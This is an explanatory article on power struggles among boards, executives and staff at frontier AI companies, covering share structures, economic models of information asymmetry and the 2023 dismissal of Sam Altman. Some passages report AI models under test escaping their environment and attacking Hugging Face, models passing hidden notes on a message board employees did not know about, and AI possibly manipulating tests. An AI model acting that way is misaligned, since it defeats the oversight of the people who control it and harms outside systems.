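# Power struggles between boards, executives and staff at frontier AI companies

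## Who decides at a frontier AI company, and what do they disagree about?

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Directors, executives and staff at these companies have fought repeatedly over how fast to build, what to release, what to keep secret and whom to serve. In the most famous case, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days. Other conflicts have led to resignations, lawsuits, the founding of rival companies and, at OpenAI in 2026, the dismissal of three safety researchers.

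Quarrels between boards and managers are common in business. Frontier AI companies differ from most because some have legal structures meant to let somebody overrule the pursuit of profit, and because many of the people who build the product have strong views on whether and how anyone should build it.

### Directors, executives and technical staff

The board is the group of directors who legally oversee a company. Directors can usually appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they approve the largest transactions. They do not run the company from day to day, and most have other jobs.

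Executives run a frontier AI company. They hire and dismiss staff, divide computing capacity among teams, negotiate with investors and propose release dates. The board gives them their authority and can withdraw it, but executives make far more decisions than any board could review.

Technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build, test and run the models, have no general right as employees to vote on the company's direction. They can argue, resign and, within limits, disclose what they know. Disclosure is the most restricted of these options. Confidentiality agreements cover much of what staff learn at work, and a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company publicly, can still bind them after they leave. Whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report lawbreaking, so they may not protect a researcher who discloses information about a release they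 consider reckless but that is legal.

Safety staff, who work to find and reduce the risks of the company's models, are in much the same position. Their objections are not binding unless executives or directors have given them a formal say. OpenAI did so in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The policy makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal advocates critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out that this assignment is missing from a second framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks the second framework, but because the assignment isn't in it, the safety staff's say rests mainly on company policy.

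### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. In American corporate law the main ones are care, which requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide, and loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information, which gives directors wide discretion but presupposes that the information reached them.

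In an ordinary company, directors exercise these duties mainly for the benefit of shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes balancing shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows directors to delay a profitable model for the sake of the public purpose but does not require them to, and they can usually defend releasing it as well. Members of the public generally cannot sue over the board's decision.

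Nonprofit control is a stronger arrangement, at least on paper. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors have a duty to its mission, and state attorneys general supervise it as a charity. A nonprofit that controls a business has the right to choose the business's directors, which can give it much more power than its financial stake alone would. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group, at the restructuring of October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, but the Foundation alone appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time.

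OpenAI Group is itself a public benefit corporation, but on safety and security issues its directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", which they would usually balance against other interests. Delaware's attorney general announced this condition, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported it. Its effect depends largely on who decides what counts as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

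### Investors, suppliers and staff shares

Investors in frontier AI companies often get less voting power for their money than they would in an ordinary company. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. People who bought Anthropic shares on the stock market can vote, but together they can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that these shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

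Contracts give outsiders a different sort of leverage. Training a model takes enormous amounts of compute (chips and the data centres that house them), and the firms that provide it are often investors as well. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help with the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026. Suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release payments and what happens if rent goes unpaid. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company. The rights still matter because executives planning the next model have to keep the support of those who will finance and host it.

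Staff have a financial stake too. Technology companies usually pay employees partly in shares or in options to buy shares later at a fixed price. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the company may arrange a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors. The price depends on what investors think the company is worth, so a boardroom crisis shortly before the sale can cost employees a great deal of money. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can sell on the open market, subject to restrictions. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

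It is hard to say in general which side staff equity helps. Employees still waiting to sell their shares have a reason to want stability, and perhaps to defend a chief executive whom investors trust, while those who have already sold can more easily afford to resign on principle.

### Who can remove the person at the top

In a simple company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. All the companies compared here have changed this arrangement.

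Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, use dual-class shares. These typically give founders and insiders 10 or even 20 votes per share, against one for an ordinary share (Fortune, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to a news item on the online trading platform Webull. Meta's board could in principle dismiss him, but he could then elect a different board.

SpaceX went further. Its May 2026 filing, made shortly before it listed its shares, lets only holders of its Class B shares remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and Musk holds most of those shares, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). Axios put his share of all votes at 85%, while Fortune (2026), citing an investors' letter, put it at 79%, with 42% of the equity. In their *Letter to SpaceX*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, officials responsible for large public pension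 funds in New York and California, called the reported terms more restrictive than those at Meta or Alphabet and objected that removing Musk would require his own vote.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of that vote. Other employees receive a separate class of share that lets them vote on certain limited matters. These employee votes may matter more than they seem to, since Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

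| Company | Who can remove the leader | Who stands behind that decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group can dismiss the chief executive | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and can replace them |
| Anthropic | The board can dismiss the chief executive | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors; a shareholder vote in which the founders have a majority elects three |
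| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management can replace the head of the unit | Alphabet's board, which shareholders elect under a dual-class system |
| Meta | The board can dismiss the chief executive, who can replace the head of the AI unit | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with about 60% of the votes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Only Class B shareholders can remove SpaceX's chief executive, who can replace the head of the AI unit | Elon Musk, the chief executive, who holds most Class B shares |

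The entries for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives are based on the ordinary rule that a board appoints and dismisses a company's officers. The entries for the heads of AI units are based on the parent company's ownership, which normally lets its management replace the head of a division unless a contract says otherwise.

### The recurring disputes

The oldest argument is about speed versus caution, usually whether a model has been tested enough and whether to hold it back when the evidence is unclear. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback.

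Research and product teams compete for the same chips and often the same people. An uncertain experiment may need several months of computing time that could otherwise serve paying customers. At OpenAI, the argument extends to the company's purpose. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) accuses OpenAI of turning commerce from a means of financing its mission into an end in itself, while OpenAI maintains that its structure makes the mission and commercial success "advance together".

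Disputes over whether to publish research or keep it secret are awkward because both sides can appeal to safety. Publishing lets outsiders check a company's claims, but it also helps competitors and people who would misuse the technology. OpenAI said at its founding that it intended to make certain patents and research public, and later restricted access to its most capable models, citing both competition and safety.

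Military use raises the question of whom the company should serve. Some staff see work for their country's armed forces as a duty, while others see it as a reason to leave. Offending a government customer can also harm the company. In 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

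The last disagreement is over who should control very capable systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. OpenAI once promised to reserve control of AGI for its nonprofit, but Not For Private Gain found that since the restructuring the nonprofit has no right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety decisions and the choice of directors.

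These disputes do not always set staff against management. A researcher may want to publish freely and still oppose a military contract, and an executive may hold back one model while hurrying the next. Money, a shortage of experienced people and the possible consequences of a mistake make all these disputes harder to settle.

Anthropic had about $900 billion in contractual commitments in its final prospectus, by Zinner's account, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that an earlier version of the filing included $417 billion in future leases. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so a year's bills come to slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. The company can pay them, since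 it has large reserves and expects to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales it completed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). But it orders computing capacity well before it expects to use it and must pay whether or not a model is ready, so a delay that safety staff regard as prudent also has a cost that the finance department can calculate.

Financial pressure can affect even the people whose job is to resist it. The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases. Nobody has shown such bias, and Kolter's testimony about the two delays is some evidence against it.

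Staff have bargaining power because few people have experience training frontier models, and competitors want to hire them. They can also start their own companies, as former OpenAI staff did with Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. An executive who overrules a senior researcher therefore risks creating a rival, and a board that dismisses a popular executive risks losing the people who make the company valuable. This bargaining power is strongest for people whom competitors would pay to hire, and a safety researcher whose work slows down releases may have fewer offers.

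Anthropic told prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). People who take this literally will not treat a release date as an ordinary business decision. But an executive who believes it may also want to move faster, if they think a less careful company will otherwise develop the technology first. Mowshowitz finds this reasoning in Anthropic's filing, which he reads to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

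Some of the danger is already real. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI patched the affected system after a crash on 4 July and resumed the tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face.

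## Why does knowing more give executives and researchers power over a board?

In May 2026, weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's directors could hardly have acted in May on a danger that nobody at the company had yet recognised. Even when somebody does recognise a danger, the news has to pass through managers and executives to reach the board, and each person on the way usually knows more about it than the next. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry.

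Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people can control AI development only if they have information, authority, independence and time. Company law gives directors authority, but they get most of their information from the executives they supervise and have little time to check it.

### How information reaches the board

| Information | Who sees it first | Who summarises it for the board | What a part-time director can check |
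|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | The researchers who prepare a training run | Heads of research and the chief executive | Written policies and outside complaints, but rarely the data |
| Test results | The staff who run the tests | Safety staff draft a report and executives approve it | The report and any outside evaluator's findings |
| Incidents | Engineers and monitoring software | Response teams, then executives | Incident records, if the director knows there was an incident |
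| Computing budgets | Executives who sign the contracts and managers who divide the capacity | The finance chief | Total spending, but rarely each team's actual share |
| Release plans | Research and product executives | The chief executive | The proposed date and the evidence that comes with it |

The rows on training data and computing budgets follow the usual division of work in a technology company. The other rows also draw on policies OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

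Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, specialists assess the models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after making that decision. The board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks competitors already create. Otherwise, they normally learn of the decision after executives have made it, although the feedback lets them see what staff objected to.

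Whoever judges the severity of an incident has considerable influence over what a board learns, because an incident that an engineer classes as minor may go no further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several ways to detect incidents, including automated monitoring, employee reports and the press. Staff then judge how severe an incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams". The description does not mention the board, although the separate, detailed response plan may. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly see a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of them about which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

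Some boards can demand more information than executives choose to send. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 companies, found that only three had a board-level risk committee. One of these, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can review management's decisions and require reports, but only the board can reverse a decision. Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it had often asked for information or more data before its final review, according to Not For Private Gain. His testimony is good evidence that a determined committee can get more than executives first offer, but we can't tell from it how often the committee failed to ask about something because nobody had mentioned it.

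Directors need expertise to ask the right questions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites research on large public companies in which only 23% of directors described themselves as fluent in AI. Directors of frontier AI companies probably know more. Kolter, for example, is a professor of machine learning. But even an expert can't repeat months of testing in the days before a board meeting.

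Directors can also keep information from each other. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a technology committee's chair who does not tell the rest of the board about problems an audit found in an AI system, so they approve the system's wider use on incomplete information.

### Compartmentalisation and secrecy

Compartmentalisation also restricts the flow of information between colleagues, by limiting knowledge of a project, dataset or method to the staff judged to need it. Under its policy, Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while the rest of its regular-clearance staff receive a version with a few redactions. OpenAI gives only authorised personnel access to unreleased models and monitors how the models are used. It also protects the models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned,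 with measures such as approval by several people.

AI companies have good reasons to restrict access to information internally. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of an enormous investment and can remove the model's safeguards. Researchers often move between competitors, and someone who knows only one part of a training method can take less of it with them. Some test results would help a person trying to build a biological weapon. Anthropic also recommends compartmentalisation as a defence against AI models themselves, since a model with access to less of the company has fewer opportunities for sabotage. For the most capable systems, it recommends controls that would prevent even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on how staff may use the models.

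Restricting information to compartments also determines who can object with evidence. A researcher who suspects that another team has trained a model unsafely may not be allowed to see that team's data, and others can easily respond that the researcher doesn't have all the facts. The few people with access to several compartments become hard to contradict. An executive who controls the access list can exclude a critic for a plausible security reason, and nobody can tell from the list whether the motive was security or convenience. Staff can exclude executives too, by keeping a method within a small group so that nobody else can evaluate it.

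Teams that assess risks across the whole company partly make up for compartmentalized information, so changes to such teams matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounted a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. This could make compartments less of an obstacle to oversight, but whoever controls the logs would learn a great deal about everyone else.

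Secrecy is greatest for models that a company uses only internally. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so a director may learn of a problem from the news. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, so regulators depend on what the company discloses. Directors are better placed than regulators because they can demand documents, but they too lose an independent check on what executives tell them.

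*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites evidence that companies already use some models internally long before releasing them, and warns that they may have strong reasons never to release their best future systems. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also mentioned pressures against secrecy, such as the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

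Companies have different reasons for keeping quiet about internal models. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), describing how staff use them could reveal proprietary methods, while admitting that they work with little human supervision could attract scrutiny. A competitor would want to know the methods, but a board needs to know how much supervision the models have. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but the company makes that determination itself.

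### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority often lies with whoever has the relevant information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but usually won't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly similar things. The same can happen at every level of a company. Shareholders have limited control over directors, executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

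In their model, a superior and a subordinate, here a board and an executive, choose one of several possible projects or none. Some projects are so bad that an uninformed board would rather choose none than pick one at random. With probability E, the board learns enough to judge the projects and chooses the best one for its purposes, which is worth 1 to it. If the board doesn't learn enough, there is a probability e that the executive does and proposes the project the executive likes best. The board approves it because an informed proposal is better on average than doing nothing. The proposed project is worth 1 to the board with probability a, and 0 otherwise. If neither side learns enough, no project goes ahead.

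Leaving out the cost of gathering information, the board can expect:

E + (1 − E) · e · a

The numbers in this table are hypothetical. In every row, a is 0.6, so the executive's favourite project suits the board 60% of the time.

| Situation | Board knows enough to choose | Executive's proposal decides | Nothing goes ahead | Value to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% | 0.632 |
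| E = 0.5, e = 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.77 |
| E = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.65 |

In the first row the board has all the formal authority, yet it follows the executive's proposal in 72% of cases. The board gets 0.2 from its own choices and 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.432 from the executive's, for a total of 0.632. If the board learns more, raising E to 0.5, the total rises to 0.77. But closer oversight can discourage the executive from looking for good projects, because the board is more likely to choose something else. If e falls to 0.5 as a result, the total is only 0.65, barely more than in the first row even though the board knows far more. If e fell below 0.44, the board would be worse off than in the first row.

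The same model explains why executives may not want a well-informed board. Executives always like the project when their own proposal decides, but only some of the time when the board chooses. Suppose the board's favourite project has the same 0.6 probability of suiting the executive. An executive with a 0.9 chance of finding their own favourite then does better if the board stays ignorant. Aghion and Tirole show that, if passing on information takes no effort, a subordinate benefits from helping the superior learn more only if the superior's preferred project is likelier to suit them than they are to find a good project on their own. An able executive who disagrees with the board therefore has the least reason to inform it.

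### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, found a similar problem in directors' two jobs. Directors advise the chief executive, who usually welcomes this because good advice makes projects more successful. They also monitor the chief executive and may impose a different project, which reduces the chief executive's control. Information from the chief executive makes the board better at both jobs, so the chief executive cannot get better advice without risking more interference.

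In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive decides whether to share information, and the board then decides how closely to monitor. The 2005 working-paper version gives the probability that the board takes over the decision as I × (v + g²) if the board has the information and I × g² if it does not. I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, g is the distance between the project the chief executive wants and the one shareholders want, and v is the uncertainty the chief executive would still have after hearing the board's advice. Sharing information therefore raises that probability by I × v, which grows with the board's independence.

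A chief executive who values control highly enough tells the board everything if its independence is below a certain threshold, and nothing if it is above. The more the chief executive values control, the lower the threshold. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that interferes less but is told more. In other cases they do best with a strict board, even though it has to rely only on what it learns for itself.

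Adams and Ferreira argue that a board may struggle to punish a chief executive for keeping quiet. Part-time directors may not know what information they need, so they can't easily tell a chief executive who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. They also consider having one board advise and another monitor, as companies in some countries do. The chief executive then talks freely to the advisers, but one who values control enough still won't volunteer information to the monitors.

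### How well the models fit AI companies

Frontier AI companies meet several of the conditions under which Aghion and Tirole expect a superior to lose real authority. Directors have little time to cover many matters, and competition makes release decisions urgent. The more urgent a decision is, the more likely a superior is to approve a proposal after only a brief look. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the finished annual report usually have to rubber-stamp it. A safety committee that first sees the evidence just before a planned launch is in a similar position.

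Their warning about discouraging initiative applies only when the subordinate is searching for something new and nobody knows in advance which choice is best. They contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows what misconduct is and closer monitoring simply improves behaviour. Choosing a research direction resembles their model, but skipping a required safety test is closer to embezzlement. Constant second-guessing by a board might well reduce researchers' initiative, but that is a weak argument against checking whether they ran the tests they promised.

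The basic model also assumes that any project an executive would propose is no worse for the board than doing nothing. An unsafe release may be worse. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole show that a poorly informed superior keeps some power if one of the possible projects is harmful and the evidence can be verified. The superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the harmful project. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence about risk.

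Evidence from staff helps a board only if the board can easily verify it. Directors can read a safety document, but they can't easily tell whether staff left out a test that went badly. The model may also make the evidence unreliable. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

Both economic models assume that an executive who has information understands it. At OpenAI, AI models under test had left each other notes on a message board that employees did not know existed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). To discover this, directors would have needed someone to examine the AI models' activity more closely, rather than more pressure on executives. This need gives power to the researchers who build and interpret monitoring tools.

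Both models assume that directors know when they lack information and can allow for it, so the models fail most seriously when somebody misleads the board. An executive who leaves one incident out of a long briefing, or describes it inaccurately, can make directors feel well informed when they aren't. OpenAI's directors said in 2023 that Altman had kept important matters from them, though the details are contested.

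The earlier illustration can be extended to include misleading reports, although this step is not part of Aghion and Tirole's model. Suppose again that E is 0.5 and e is 0.9, but that a misleading report makes one in five of the board's own choices wrong. The board's expected value falls from 0.77 to 0.67 if the wrong choices are merely worthless, and to 0.57 if each does as much harm as a good choice does good. The second figure is lower than the 0.632 that the board could expect when it knew much less.

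The case for a friendly board is also weaker at a frontier AI company than at an ordinary one. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive shares information partly to get useful advice. Directors may have a lot to offer on finance or government policy but little on how to train an AI model, so the chief executive has less reason to be open about training. Adams and Ferreira also measure success by shareholder value. OpenAI's nonprofit board exists partly to protect people who own no shares, and a friendly board that benefits shareholders could leave those people worse off.

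Finally, each model has only one insider who can inform the board. A frontier AI company has hundreds, many of whom disagree with the chief executive, and some can influence directors just by threatening to leave. Directors who speak to insiders privately can compare several accounts, but must then judge who is right. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a more formal channel, a team of auditors who report directly to the board, but warns that senior management can capture the team.

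## What did OpenAI's board say it was not told before it dismissed Sam Altman?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, and gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave some in an interview six months later. More came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which lawyers questioned several of the people involved under oath. The judge dismissed the lawsuit in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk's side wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers asked how carefully the directors had acted, so the testimony covers both points at length.

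### The board in 2023

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, who now works for Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former member of Congress. Nobody had replaced them by November.

Three of the six remaining directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three from outside were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018; and Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who had joined in 2021.

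The vacancies made Altman easier to dismiss. The three outside directors needed only one ally for a majority on the six-member board, and Sutskever was willing. On a board of nine, they would have needed two. The bylaws also let a majority remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and its directors had to serve its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in May 2026 that a board with this duty may normally dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, and should not accept one who fails to give it complete and reliable information (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers had hired him at $1,500 an hour, and he answered their questions on the assumption that their version of events was true. His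 testimony can help readers judge how serious the alleged failures would be, but it isn't evidence that they happened.

### What directors said Altman had not told them

Toner was interviewed on The TED AI Show in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, released on 28 May 2024. She accused Altman of withholding information for years and, in some cases, of "outright lying to the board", according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She was not under oath, and she had lost her board seat in the conflict.

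Toner's best-supported accusation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without informing the board in advance, and that directors found out on Twitter. She repeated this in a sworn deposition that the jury watched in May 2026, Daily Journal reported. Zilis, who was a director at the time of the release, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that it happened "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, because she is the mother of four of Musk's children.

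Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied to Toner in 2024 and did not dispute that the board was not told about ChatGPT before its release. They said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. Executives may have thought the release too minor to report, but the board had no say in that judgement.

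Toner also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other partners. According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, he meanwhile presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. This mattered because OpenAI's structure required most directors to have no financial stake in the business. OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start it, and that it had always intended the arrangement to be temporary. It also said that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024, he no longer owned it. OpenAI's replies addressed what Altman stood to gain, but not Toner's complaint that he hadn't told the board.

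In the most serious accusation, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well these worked. The most detailed evidence about a safety review comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, though it concerns what Altman allegedly told her, not the board. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, according to TechYes (2026).

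The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. Sutskever, who had written about the episode at the time, said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He also said that, in hindsight, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed one. Murati could testify directly to what Altman told her, so her testimony is evidence that he made a false statement to a colleague, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the review or that Altman misled the board about it.

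Toner's last example concerned a paper she and her co-authors published in October 2023, which presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, while they were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. Transformer noted that this matched earlier reports in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

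Sutskever testified that he too thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and supported the idea at least at one point. A chief executive may reasonably object when a director publicly praises a competitor, and may try to persuade others that she should leave. Toner accuses Altman of using false statements to do so, and she presumably learned of those statements from the directors who heard them.

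OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment on the interview. Taylor and Summers wrote that they did not accept Toner's and McCauley's claims, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. However, they joined the board only after the events in question. At the trial on 12 May 2026, Altman disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Futurism reported that when Molo asked whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a toxic culture of lying, Altman replied that he had not heard her testimony.

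### How Sutskever and Murati built the case

Sutskever said in his deposition that by November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He hadn't made a plan, because he saw no chance of success until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of 2023 gave him that chance. He gave the jury a similar account in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

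Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns to her. He later discussed them with all three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He told the lawyers he had thought dismissal was appropriate. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

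Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, because he had been having the discussions only with them. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that his memos would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed that Altman, if he knew about the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". As a result, Altman and Brockman, the two people best placed to contest the accusations, had no opportunity to do so. Sutskever thought he had probably also shown the finished memo to Murati, but to nobody else at OpenAI.

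Murati had supplied most, and possibly all, of the screenshots. They included a review of Altman that she had written and text messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever also relied heavily on what she told him. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo with him and asked where he had got his information.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else might have confirmed it |
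|---|---|---|
| Altman misrepresented Kwon's opinion about a safety review | Murati, who had dealt with both men | Kwon |
| Altman had to leave Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, because of similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what Brad Lightcap, another executive, had told her | Lightcap |
| Altman retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback | Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between them |
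| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own dealings with Altman | Pachocki |

Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon about these claims. He said he had not thought to do so because he "fully believed" what Murati told him. The claim about Y Combinator reached him third-hand, and he never checked it. In the memo he had suggested that the directors might want to talk to colleagues including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether they had.

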